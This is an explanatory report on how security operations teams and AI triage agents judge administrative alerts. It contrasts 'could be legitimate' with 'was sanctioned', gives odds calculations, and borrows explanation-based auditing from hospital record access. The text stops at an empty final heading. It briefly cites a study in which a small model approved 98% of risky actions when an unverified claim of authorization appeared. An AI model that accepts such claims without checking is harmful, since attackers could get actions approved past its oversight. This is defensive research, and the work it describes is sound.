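# Checking administrative activity against authorization records

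## How security teams and their AI agents judge administrative activity

System administrators need unusual powers over a computer network, such as opening sessions on other people's machines, creating accounts and installing software across a whole company. Attackers who break into the network want the same powers and often use the same tools. Security teams therefore receive a steady flow of alerts about activity that may be ordinary maintenance or an intrusion, and they have to decide which. One way is to look for an authorization record, in which someone with the authority to do so permits a particular person, tool or action. A typical example is a change ticket, which is a request to alter a system, approved by a manager before the work begins. Analysts do not always look for such a record, and some of the AI agents that now share their work are not connected to the systems that hold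 these records.

### From detection rule to verdict

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Large and medium-sized companies, government bodies and infrastructure operators run SOCs, either with their own staff or through an outside provider. Analysts handle alerts, and engineers maintain the detection rules and tools.

In an invented case, a database administrator's account opens a remote PowerShell session from a laptop to a file server at 22:40 on a Tuesday. PowerShell is a command language built into Windows, and a remote session lets someone type commands on one machine and run them on another. The server records the event in its log. Many organizations also install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs and commands running on each machine. The server log and the EDR software both feed the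 security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store where analysts can search the logs of many machines at once. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that some attackers clear or alter the logs on the machines they enter, so central storage also helps protect the records.

Detection rules run over the incoming logs. One of this company's rules matches any remote PowerShell session to a server outside office hours, so the SIEM raises an alert and adds a ticket to the queue. A tier-1 analyst, the most junior kind, then triages the alert by either closing it as harmless or escalating it to a more senior analyst for deeper investigation.

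Some researchers have done this job themselves to study it. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a university SOC whose tier-1 analysts were students. An analyst claimed an alert, read its addresses and timestamps, looked them up in several unconnected tools, wrote down the findings and chose whether to close or escalate the alert. Analysts often based that decision on rules of thumb and unwritten experience. The students closed the most alerts, but they had less access to internal systems than the tier-2 analysts and so could see less of the organization's own records.

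Analysts also had little time for each alert. SOCs process tens of thousands of alerts a day and confirm a compromise in only a negligible fraction, according to Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Engineers deliberately write many rules broadly so that few attacks go undetected. As a result, in many alerts the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organization. An analyst can establish this only by checking local context.

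### Why an administrator and an intruder leave the same log line

The 22:40 session is an example of dual-use activity, meaning actions common to both ordinary administration and intrusions. Attackers who rely on it are "living off the land", using tools already present or trusted in the victim's systems instead of bringing their own malware. CISA wrote its guidance on the practice with other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, drawing partly on real intrusions. In one, attackers who lived off the land throughout held long-term access and took over the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network. CISA's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with permission, use the same methods, and defenders rarely notice.

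The log entry for the remote PowerShell session holds an account name, a source, a destination and a time. An intruder who has stolen the administrator's password and works from the administrator's laptop produces the same entry. Detailed logging adds the commands, but many organizations keep the default settings, which often leave out the detail an analyst would need to tell the intruder from the administrator. Even a full list of commands may not be enough, because administrators and intruders both list users, check what is running and copy files.

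A new administrator account raises the same difficulty. An administrator may create one for a new colleague, and an intruder may create one to keep access after someone resets the stolen password. The log shows which account created the new one and which privileges it received, but not the reason.

Remote-support tools let a technician see and control a distant computer, and helpdesks install them every day. The installer carries the vendor's valid digital signature no matter who runs it, so a scan for known malware doesn't flag it. Many of these tools can run commands on every machine they manage, including domain controllers. Organizations sometimes make the problem worse by exempting familiar tools from their controls. CISA's red teams keep finding that organizations have made overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft utility for running programs on other machines, because administrators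 need it for their jobs.

Another cause, according to CISA, is that security staff often work apart from the IT department and its routines. An analyst who looks at the 22:40 session may not know that the database team planned maintenance for that night, and any record of the plan sits in a system that another department runs.

### Two meanings of "benign"

Analysts usually have to label an alert when they close it, and most labelling schemes start from three classes. A true positive is an alert on malicious activity. A false positive is a false alarm. A benign true positive is an alert whose rule correctly matched real activity that turns out to be harmless or expected.

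Vendors define "false positive" differently, and Microsoft's definition varies even between its own products. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts*, written for a product that monitors user identities, reserves the term for activity that did not happen. Its *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, for a product that monitors cloud applications, applies the term to any alert on non-malicious activity. Under that same guide, however, analysts should record a benign true positive if an administrator was authorized to create an unusual number of virtual machines, but a false positive if an administrator was authorized to delete an unusual amount of cloud storage. Such inconsistencies may explain some of the wide disagreement about how many alerts are false. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which presents an AI triage system of the same name, cites industry estimates of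 40 to 45% and research that puts the rate near 99%.

For administrative activity, a more serious ambiguity is that the benign label can mean either that someone authorized the activity or only that it has an innocent explanation. In the virtual-machine case just mentioned, Microsoft's guide tells the analyst to confirm that the administrator was authorized. For a login from an unusual country, under the same guide, it is enough that the user is known to be there. In both cases, the guide tells the analyst to apply the same label and dismiss the alert.

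Harmless activity may still have been carried out in the wrong way. lopes.id's *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026), a blog post by a security practitioner, gives an example from Amazon's cloud service, where each customer has an all-powerful "root" account meant for rare emergencies. A rule that matches every root login is triggered every week because someone on the platform team keeps using root for a task that a limited account could do. The rule has correctly detected a root login and no attacker is involved, but the employee is bypassing the proper route.

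The menus analysts use to close incidents seldom distinguish approved activity from activity that only seems harmless. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, analysts must give a reason for closing an incident, and one option is "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected". An analyst could expect the 22:40 session because a ticket announced it, or because database administrators often work late. Expel, which runs SOC services for other companies, lists its closing reasons in *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*. It uses "benign" when a rule matched the activity it was looking for, such as PsExec use, but the context does not represent a threat. That definition does not require approval. Someone who later reads either label cannot tell whether the analyst checked for permission.

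Both menus also let an analyst close an alert without finding out whether it was an attack, using the label "Undetermined" in Sentinel or "Inconclusive" at Expel.

### What an investigation agent does

An investigation agent is a language model with search tools that gathers evidence on an alert and proposes or makes the triage decision. The model receives the alert and instructions, then chooses what to look up and issues a request, such as a SIEM query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues making requests this way until it judges that it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on the number of steps. It then writes a verdict with reasons.

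Banstola and colleagues built such an agent for their university SOC and published its trace for one real alert, about an internal machine in contact with a server that attackers were thought to control. The agent:

1. retrieved the network logs for the two addresses from Splunk, a SIEM product;
2. looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, a public reputation service, where 17 of 95 security engines flagged it;
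3. searched Sentinel for the machine's internal address;
4. used the records of address assignments to identify the device;
5. found the device's owner in the organization's user directory;
6. wrote a report that judged the machine likely compromised and recommended isolating it.

The agent could also search the web, domain registrations, a threat-intelligence service and an inventory of the organization's equipment. The paper lists no source of change tickets or approvals. The system connects to ticketing software, but uses it to load the security alerts. The lack of approval records made no difference for this alert, because the outside domain had a bad reputation. The 22:40 session involves no outside domain. The same agent could identify whose account and laptop were used and which server was involved, but it would have no way to check whether anyone had approved the work.

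In a small evaluation, two of the researchers who built the agent handled eight tickets with and without it, and it saved them about 40% of the time on average. Another ticket shows how much the agent's verdict can depend on which evidence it examines. It first reported an attack on a web server, based on the alert's signature and the sender's reputation. It did not read the traffic until the analyst told it to, and then it found that the rule had been triggered by a request for an image whose filename contained the word "Reverse".

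CORTEX divides the work among several agents. One assigns the alert to a workflow, others collect evidence for that workflow, and the last combines the results into a verdict of "actionable" or "non-actionable". The agents' tools retrieve user records, equipment records, raw logs, summaries of past behaviour and prepared reports. Another tool writes the outcome back to the incident record. Change and approval records are again absent. Wei and colleagues print the instructions for each workflow, so readers can see what decides a case instead.

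For a new or altered account, the agents look up the user's roles and treat the alert as actionable only if the user has administrator privileges. A manager's approval doesn't change the result, so the new colleague's approved administrator account always goes to a human, while an ordinary account created by an intruder does not. A PowerShell alert is actionable only if the code looks malicious and the user is an administrator. If an intruder typed routine commands through a stolen administrator account, the alert would therefore count as non-actionable. Installing a remote-support tool has no workflow of its own and would probably fall under a general one, in which the agents may search the logs and then recommend closing the alert, escalating it or asking for more information. In the final report, though, "Undetermined", which the paper defines as insufficient evidence, is a subclass of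 non-actionable.

Practitioners know that other records could help. The lopes.id post says an automated check should look up change tickets and temporary access grants, among other things, before an alert reaches a language model.

### Why the two errors differ

A wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. One of them, a manager, described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. The model had no information about the backup schedule, and the large encrypted transfers looked like data theft. The alerts were a nuisance, but a person who knew the schedule could dismiss each one.

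A wrong closure usually has no such remedy. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, and in their tests five common agent designs each missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts. For this reason, most of the practitioners in the interviews wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a human. CORTEX similarly treats an alert as actionable if any one workflow marks it as actionable.

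Published accuracy figures can blur the distinction between false alarms and missed threats. Wei and colleagues report that CORTEX had a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the better of two single-agent systems, and present this as fewer false alarms. But their definition of the rate counts non-actionable verdicts that turned out to be wrong, which are missed threats. It is therefore unclear which of the two errors became less common.

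Leaning towards escalation also takes up analysts' time, and more of it as alert volume grows. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its agent wrongly escalates 1% of them. The eight tickets that Banstola and colleagues timed took about 13 minutes each by hand. At that rate, the 100 needless escalations would take analysts about 22 hours a day.

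## The difference between "could be legitimate" and "was sanctioned"

In an invented case, the account of an administrator called Lee installs a remote-support tool on the database server DB-07 at 02:14. A detection rule matches the installation, and the alert lists the account, the server, the tool and the time. An analyst or an agent now has to decide whether to close it. Someone who calls the installation legitimate could mean any of five things:

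1. An innocent story fits the evidence. At least one harmless explanation exists that nothing in the logs contradicts.
2. The account had the technical permission. The access controls on DB-07 allowed Lee's account to install software.
3. The activity is usual. Lee's account, or accounts like it, often does this kind of thing on this kind of machine at this kind of hour.
4. The user says it was theirs. When an analyst asks, Lee claims the installation.
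5. Someone with authority over DB-07 approved this action, and what the account then did stayed within the approval.

Only the last claim amounts to sanction. The approval may be a specific authorization, which covers one stated occasion, such as this installation on this night. It may instead be a standing authorization, which permits a tool, a role or a kind of action in general, but its terms must cover what Lee's account did on DB-07. An action can be sanctioned before any record of the approval exists. If the head of the database team agreed to the installation by phone at 02:00, Lee had approval, but the SOC cannot find it until somebody writes it down.

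### How the 02:14 installation fares on each claim

A harmless explanation only has to be possible, so an analyst can quickly think of one without ruling out an intruder. For example, the database might have had a fault, and Lee might have installed the tool so that the software vendor's engineer could connect and examine it. The alert is consistent with that explanation, but it is also consistent with an intruder who has Lee's password and installed the tool to get back into DB-07 after Lee changes it.

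Technical permission is hardly worth looking up, because the installation succeeded. Lee's account almost certainly had the necessary privileges, unless an attacker exploited a flaw to get round the access controls. Privileges also don't show what the organization wanted. A person can have technical permission without sanction, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used valid credentials to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database in return for around $5,000. He knew that the department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the federal computer-crime statute, but the Court held that the statute did not cover the search. It read the statute as applying a "gates-up-or-down" test, based on whether a person can or cannot enter a given part of a system. The Court agreed that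 the search broke department policy, and it decided only that technical permission is what matters for that crime.

A SOC needs a baseline to judge whether activity is usual. CISA advises organizations to establish which tools their administrators use, which commands they run, when they are active and which devices they work on. If Lee installs the same tool on a database server most months, usually at night, the 02:14 installation is ordinary. But people also repeat unapproved actions. The employee in the lopes.id example logs in to the root account every week. CISA also calls it a common misconception that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere.

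An analyst could message Lee, who could reply that they did the installation themselves. But an intruder who controls the account may be able to read the message and answer it. Even a truthful reply establishes only who made the change, not whether anyone approved it. Language models can treat a claim of approval as if it had been verified. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that one small model approved 9% of risky actions when a note marked the claim of authorization as unverified, and 98% when the same claim appeared without the note.

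To establish that the installation was sanctioned, the SOC would need to find that someone entitled to approve changes to DB-07 had agreed to Lee installing the tool, say between 02:00 and 03:00. It would then have to compare the approval with the events. The approval would not cover the same account installing the tool on DB-08 or doing the work at 04:30. Even a perfect match would not prove that Lee did the work, since an intruder using Lee's account during the approved hour would match as well.

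### The argument for requiring approval

The case for making approval a condition of closure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can choose activity that has an innocent story.
2. Such a story therefore barely separates attacks from routine work.
3. An approval that the attacker cannot write separates them better.
4. Closing an alert ends its review.
5. Closure should therefore rest on approval.

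Attackers who live off the land deliberately choose activity that looks innocent, but many know little about the victim's routines, and sooner or later most have to do something that no administrator would. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe an intruder who broke into a database server at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in November 2021 and downloaded files to it within two minutes. The intruder then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts, and both set off alerts. Nobody needs an approval record to recognize an attack like that. Approval records matter for detecting careful intruders and the early, quiet steps of an intrusion, such as installing a remote-support tool.

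An innocent explanation that fits the logs is weak evidence that an action was sanctioned, because unsanctioned activity can produce the same logs. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, make this point about a related problem, finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They separate a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the connections it opens, from its identity, such as the name of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave alike but differ in identity. A detector that uses only behaviour must give twins the same result, so if one is an AI agent and the other is an ordinary script, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 simulated agents and a set of harmless programs. Two rules based on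 behaviour flagged every harmless twin, while a detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged none.

Lee and an intruder with Lee's password are harder to tell apart than these twins, because even the identity in the log is the same. If both installations leave the same entries, a rule based only on those entries cannot distinguish them, so telling them apart requires other evidence. For their agents, Canale and Soulis similarly conclude that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy and cannot be determined from behaviour.

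Analysts can test some stories, though. If a vendor's engineer needed access to DB-07, there should have been a fault beforehand and a connection from the vendor's network afterwards. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a step-by-step method for intelligence analysts, builds on this idea. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then judge the "diagnosticity" of each item, meaning how well it tells the explanations apart. A fault logged at 02:05 would be somewhat diagnostic. The fact that administrators install such tools would not be, because it is equally true if an intruder installed this one. An innocent story that is merely plausible is therefore weak evidence, but it becomes stronger as its predictions hold up.

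In practice, analysts often stop checking once activity seems plausible. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from its own alerts. The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right but correctly explained only 22 of those. In a case about developers' network traffic, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alert, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal. They did much better on a scheduled vulnerability scan. All 12 recognized it, and eight explained it using the asset database, which identified the machine's role. Intuition served these analysts well overall, but on the two real attacks, five of the 24 verdicts were wrong or missing.

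Language models are sometimes too suspicious rather than too trusting. Those tested in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) flagged many harmless events as attacks, apparently because of unusual names and high volumes of activity. An approval record would help such a model mainly by giving it grounds to dismiss harmless alerts.

Approval separates attacks from routine work only if attackers can rarely obtain it. An intruder who has Lee's password can make up a story but usually can't get the head of the database team to approve an installation. However, the same password may open the ticketing system, the wrong person may have given the approval, or the intruder may read the maintenance schedule and wait for an approved hour. Where Lee can approve Lee's own work, an intruder using Lee's account can approve it too, so the check fails completely.

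The claim that closure ends review also has critics. In *IT personel authenticating as administrators generating alerts*, a thread on the forum of the security company Rapid7, one poster recommends allowing routine administrator logins to keep the number of alerts manageable. The poster argues that a real attacker would typically set off another alert before or after taking over the account, and that the SOC can still review the logins regularly on a dashboard. If so, closing one alert loses little. Yang and colleagues provide a little evidence on how often another alert arrives. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Their data leave out alerts from software on the machines, so the real gap may be smaller. But a second alert on a careful intruder may also concern administrative activity, which an analyst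 can explain away just as easily.

Someone who accepts all four premises might still reasonably settle for a weaker standard than approval. Tsegai and colleagues built an agent system that is allowed to close an alert on "affirmative benign evidence" or after a sufficiently complete investigation, and it missed far fewer attacks than the five common designs they had tested. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts in their test came from scans of websites, which an analyst would rarely mistake for maintenance. The test therefore doesn't show how well the weaker standard would handle an installation like Lee's.

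Nearly all such alerts are harmless, but that does not make them safe to close unread. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million alerts at a supercomputing centre, of which only 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. They classed 49% as "benign triggers", another name for benign true positives. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, the SOC practitioners interviewed likewise attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. If failed attacks count as safe to ignore, an analyst at the centre who closed every alert unread would have been right 99.99% of the time but would have missed every successful attack. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor guide to whether closing alerts is safe, and a better test is how much a piece of evidence changes the odds.

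### What a story and a record do to the odds

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 alerts are attacks. An innocent explanation fits 99% of the harmless alerts and 90% of the attacks. An authorization record that matches the event's actor, target, action and time exists for 80% of the harmless alerts and 2% of the attacks.

| Finding | Harmless alerts | Attacks | Chance that an alert is an attack |
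|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| An innocent story fits | 980.1 | 9 | 0.91% |
| A matching record exists | 792 | 0.2 | 0.025% |
| No matching record exists | 198 | 9.8 | 4.7% |

The last column shows the share of alerts in each row that are attacks. For alerts with a story, that is 9 / (9 + 980.1), or 0.91%, barely different from the starting chance of 1%. A SOC that closed every alert with a story would close nine of the ten attacks, while one that closed only alerts with a matching record would close one attack in 50.

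The gap comes from how often each finding occurs in attacks compared with harmless work. Finding a story multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Finding a matching record multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.80, or 0.025, so it divides them by 40.

Without a matching record, the chance of an attack rises to 4.7%, so more than 95% of these alerts are still harmless. A missing record is poor grounds for accusing Lee. The SOC should mark the alert "unresolved", because it has neither found authorization nor ruled it out. The rule also gives analysts more work, since they would receive 208 such alerts, compared with 11 if the SOC closed every alert that had a plausible innocent explanation.

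The result depends mostly on the share of attacks with a matching record, here 2%. If that share were 20%, because intruders forged approvals or waited for approved hours, the chance of an attack despite a match would rise tenfold to 0.25%. At 80%, records would be as common among attacks as among harmless alerts, so a match would leave the chance at 1%. The share of harmless work with a record matters much less for safety. If it fell from 80% to 40%, only 0.05% of matched alerts would be attacks, but analysts would have 604 unmatched alerts to handle.

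The comparison also depends on the assumption that a story fits 90% of attacks. If analysts tested each story so thoroughly that it survived in only 10% of attacks but still in 99% of harmless cases, an alert with a surviving story would be an attack about 0.10% of the time. That is four times the risk with a matching record, but about a tenth of the risk without any check. A SOC with poor records and good investigators might reasonably prefer to test stories.

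The objection about harmless alerts is still partly valid. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, as Yang and colleagues found, about one in 2,000 alerts without a match would be an attack, compared with about one in 400,000 alerts with a match. A SOC with that rate of attacks may decide, because its resources are limited, not to have a person examine every unmatched alert. But an innocent explanation that nobody has tested would still be almost no help in choosing which alerts to drop.

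### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose Lee had genuine approval for the 02:14 installation and then uses the tool to copy customer records for sale. Only the installation was sanctioned, and the definition makes this clear as long as the SOC applies it to each action separately. The case is harder if Lee also persuades a manager to approve the copying by describing it as a test of the backups. The copying is then sanctioned, at least on its face, but still does harm. Approval does not guarantee that an action is harmless, so an organization that worries about dishonest staff needs other defences as well.

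The Van Buren search is a different kind of insider case because the account, the database and the type of search were all authorized, and only the purpose was not. The department permitted Van Buren to search the database only for police work, and he ran this search in exchange for money. Logs rarely record purpose, so a check that matches records on actor, target, action and time can pass an action that the full definition rejects.

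Lee might also have installed the tool without approval but with no bad intent, because the official way of connecting from home is slow. Research on shadow IT, technology that employees use without the IT department's approval, suggests that this is common. Canale and Soulis, reviewing that research, describe it as mostly well-intentioned, since employees adopt the tools to get their work done. Under the definition, Lee's shortcut is unsanctioned, which is the right result even though no attack took place, because the tool gives anyone who steals its login details a way into DB-07. CISA recommends an alert whenever someone installs a remote-access tool that the organization does not require. But recording the shortcut as an attack would be a mistake. An analyst needs a way to log it as unapproved but harmless, so that a manager can remove the tool or approve it for the future. Canale and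 Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems in which organizations, after discovering them, phased out or replaced some and kept others under formal management.

In an emergency, work may be approved only after it is done. Suppose the database on DB-07 fails at 02:10. Lee cannot reach anyone with authority, installs the tool so that the vendor can help, and has the service running again by 03:00. A manager approves the work at 09:00. An agent that examines the alert at 02:20 finds no record and should return "unresolved". If it repeats the search at 09:30, it finds an approval dated after the event.

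Whether that approval shows the work was sanctioned depends on what the organization decided beforehand. If a standing authorization lets staff on duty make urgent repairs and report them within a day, the work was already sanctioned at 02:14, and the manager's entry confirms that it stayed within the authorization's terms. Without such a rule, the work wasn't sanctioned at 02:14, and the organization has only accepted it since. A SOC can still reasonably close the alert, provided that the manager checked what happened. If the manager signed only because Lee described an emergency, the signature adds no evidence beyond Lee's own word, and an intruder posing as Lee could have obtained it too. The database's error log from 02:10 would be better evidence of an emergency.

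## Explaining each access from other records: a method from hospital audits

Hospitals have a problem similar to the SOC's in judging Lee's installation. Staff can open almost any patient's record, and nearly all of them do so to treat someone, but a few are just curious. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed searching the hospital's other records for the reason behind each access. For example, if Dr. Dave opened Alice's record and she had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access. They expressed this idea as database queries and tested it on a week of accesses at the University of Michigan Health System.

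Hospitals give staff broad access to patient records because narrow permissions are hard to maintain and can harm patients. Medical students and junior doctors may change departments every week, and a doctor who cannot open a record in an emergency may miss an allergy. Hospitals therefore log each access and look for misuse afterwards. At Michigan, a log entry held the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, but not the reason for the access. Auditors commonly read such logs only after a complaint or to protect well-known patients.

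Fabbri and LeFevre considered two simpler ways to supply the reason for an access. A hospital could make users type a reason each time, but that would burden busy staff and provide only the user's own word. It could also report which access rule let the user in, but that would show only that the system permitted the access, and many more people have permission to open a record than need to.

### A path from the patient back to the user

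An explanation template is a query that can explain many accesses of the same kind. Its conditions must form a path that starts at the patient named in a log entry, passes through other records, and ends at the user named in that same entry. In simplified form, the appointment template is:

```
SELECT Log.Id, Log.Patient, Log.User, Appointments.Date
FROM Log, Appointments
WHERE Log.Patient = Appointments.Patient
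  AND Appointments.Doctor = Log.User
```

Suppose the log shows that Dr. Dave opened Alice's record on 1 January and Bob's on 2 February. The appointments table lists Alice with Dr. Dave on the first date and Bob with Dr. Mike on the second. Dave's access to Alice's record meets both conditions because Alice had an appointment and her doctor was the user in the log. The query returns the log entry, and software can turn the result into a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on 1 January." His access to Bob's record meets only the first condition because Bob's appointment was with Mike, so the query returns nothing for it.

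A longer template can explain Bob's case. It links Bob to his appointment, the appointment to Dr. Mike, Dr. Mike to the paediatrics department, and the department to Dr. Dave, who also works there. Another template links an access to an earlier log entry in which the same user opened the same patient's record.

"Alice had an appointment with someone else" does not explain why Dr. Dave opened her record, because the path ends at the other doctor instead of reaching him. The statement would be equally true no matter which of the hospital's 12,000 users had opened the record. In the Michigan data, when a user opened a patient's record for the first time that week, the patient had an appointment, visit or new document of some kind in about 75% of cases, but one of those events involved that user in only about 11% of cases.

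The appointment query compares the patient and the doctor but not the dates, so an appointment on 1 January would also explain an access on 28 April if both were in the data. Fabbri and LeFevre limited this problem by using records from the weeks around the accesses. They also defined "decorated" templates, which can add conditions such as a time limit, but left finding such templates automatically to future work. The simple appointment template is not a full record match because it checks the actor and the target but not the action or the time.

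### How much the templates explained

The Michigan log covered one week and held over 4.5 million accesses by about 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Fabbri and LeFevre first wrote a few templates by hand, then had software find more. They tested some templates on every access and others only on first accesses, meaning the first time in the log that a user opened a particular patient's record.

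| Templates | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document involving the user | First accesses, whole week | About 11% |
| The same, plus earlier access by the same user | All accesses, whole week | 90% |
| The same, plus inferred teams | All accesses, day seven | Over 94% |
| Software-found, two links | First accesses, day seven | 34% |
| Software-found, three links | First accesses, day seven | 51% |
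| Software-found, four links, using inferred teams | First accesses, day seven | 73% |

Most of the 94% figure comes from repeat accesses. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, each with exactly one first access. The other 4 million accesses, 89% of the total, were repeats, which the repeat template explains automatically. Appointments, visits and documents explained about 11% of the first accesses, which added only around one percentage point to the share of all accesses explained. Some apparent first accesses were really repeats of accesses made before the log began, so the true share of repeats was probably higher.

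If the method explained 94% of accesses all week, as it did on day seven, about 270,000 would remain unexplained. An auditor who spent one minute on each would need 4,500 hours. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automatic Sensing for Clinical Documentation* lists a later project to evaluate the method on a health system with about one billion accesses a year. At the same rate, 60 million of those would remain unexplained.

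The result also depended on which records the software could search. Fabbri and LeFevre began with records of appointments, visits and documents, and found that many unexplained accesses were by staff in departments such as radiology and pharmacy, who seldom have appointments with patients. After they added records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology, the shortest templates explained 34% of first accesses on day seven, up from 13%.

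### Finding templates and missing team links

One person rarely knows all the reasons why staff open records, so Fabbri and LeFevre's software searches for templates instead of relying on an administrator to write them all by hand. It starts at the patient column of the log, adds one link at a time and counts how many accesses fit the path so far. If a path fits fewer than 1% of the accesses, the software drops it, because further links cannot raise the count. A path that reaches the user column becomes a candidate template.

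From the first six days of data, the search produced 277 templates, including all the handwritten ones except the template for a visit with the doctor, which was too rare to reach the 1% threshold. Fabbri and LeFevre wanted an administrator to review the candidates before use, and thought the list was short enough for that. The patent on the method, the University of Michigan's *System for explanation-based auditing of medical records data*, also allows the system to apply them automatically. That is risky, because a common path is not necessarily a permitted one. If employees often looked up their colleagues' records, a path from one employee to another could also pass the threshold.

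The database also left out many working relationships. Patients book appointments with a doctor, not with the nurse who assists, and the hospital gave doctors and nurses different department codes. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred teams from the log, assuming that people who work together open the same patients' records. For each patient whose record two users both opened, the software adds 1/*n*² to the strength of their link, where *n* is the number of users who opened that record. If two users share one patient with a third colleague and another patient with nobody else, their link has a strength of 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A patient whose record hundreds of people opened adds almost nothing to any link.

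A clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked users and divides each group into smaller ones. At the top level it found 33 groups. One consisted largely of cancer-centre staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students who were training there that week. Because the data contained no names, Fabbri and LeFevre could judge the groups only by their members' department codes.

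### Testing for false explanations

Broader teams explain more accesses, but they also make it easier to explain an access that had no good reason. If the software puts the whole hospital in one team, a patient's appointment with any employee explains every employee's access to that patient's record, as in the useless fourth explanation of Alice's case.

To measure this risk, Fabbri and LeFevre generated a fake log as large as the real one by pairing users and patients at random, then ran the templates over the combined log. They measured precision, the share of explained accesses that were real. With the 33 top-level teams and the original three kinds of record, precision was about 93%. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology records, it fell to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. The added records helped explain more real accesses, but combining them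 with broad teams also explained many fake ones.

Random pairs are an easy test because real users had opened only about three in every 10,000 possible combinations of user and patient, so a random pair seldom has an appointment on record. But people who snoop choose whom to look up. A nurse curious about a patient on the same ward may share a team with that patient's doctor, and the team template would then explain the access. The test also counts every access in the real log as legitimate, though some may have been misuse. It therefore gives no estimate of how often real misuse has an explanation on record, which is the most important figure for deciding whether an explained access is safe to ignore.

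### Diagnoses and high-risk rules

Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, extended the system to use patients' diagnoses. A cancer diagnosis might explain why someone in the cancer centre opened a record when no appointment lists that person. The aim was to filter out more accesses and leave fewer for the compliance officer, who investigates possible misuse, to read. A diagnosis is a weaker reason than an appointment because it fits every member of a department rather than one particular user.

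Many hospitals instead use rules that pick out risky accesses. US guidance from CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, recommends checking for cases in which the patient shares the user's surname, is famous or works at the hospital. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested rules of this kind on 8 million accesses from one week in a large records system. It compared how often each high-risk pattern occurred with the rate expected in theory, and counted how many of the accesses had an appropriate clinical reason. Some patterns were more common than expected. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the accesses.

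Those percentages are far below 94%, but the Michigan figure covers every access, most of them repeats, while the 2018 result covers accesses that a rule had already marked as risky. A SOC's alerts resemble those risky accesses, so the 2018 result is the better guide to what a SOC might expect. It is a minimum, since a sixth or seventh reason could have explained more of the accesses.

### How much each template proves

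Fabbri and LeFevre's system treats a record as either explaining an access or not. When several explanations fit, it lists those with the shortest paths first. But path length is a poor measure of an explanation's strength. For example, the appointment and repeat templates both need only two links, though they show very different things.

| Record found | What it supports | How misuse could still pass |
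|---|---|---|
| Appointment with the user | The user was due to treat the patient | The user reads notes unrelated to the visit |
| Test or medication order involving the user | The user had a task to do for the patient | The user places an order to justify looking |
| Document written by the user | The user did some work on the case | The user adds a note after looking |
| Appointment with a teammate | The user's team was treating the patient | A teammate with no part in the treatment looks |
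| Earlier access by the same user | The user has looked before | The earlier access was misuse too |

An appointment gives Dr. Dave a reason to open Alice's record, but it isn't an approval. The hospital doesn't approve each access individually. It has a standing authorization that lets staff open the records of patients they treat, and the appointment is evidence that this covers Dr. Dave. The evidence is fairly strong if someone else booked the appointment before the access. A note that Dr. Dave wrote afterwards is weaker evidence because he controls it.

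An earlier access by the same user doesn't show that a new one is legitimate. Suppose an intruder with Dr. Dave's password opens Alice's record on Monday, when no other record connects Dr. Dave to Alice. Monday's access has no explanation, but an auditor with thousands of others to read may miss it. When the intruder opens the record again on Tuesday, the repeat template marks the new access as explained because of Monday's intrusion.

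A safer rule would give a repeat access the same explanation as the first access, and leave it unexplained if the first had none. Auditors could then review each unexplained pair of user and patient once. If the best day-seven result, 73% of first accesses explained, held for all 500,000 pairs, about 135,000 pairs would need review that week. That is half the 270,000 accesses left by the headline figure, and repetition alone would no longer count as an explanation. Explanations carried over from a first access should also expire, because an appointment in January does not explain opening the record in June.

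### What carries over to system administration

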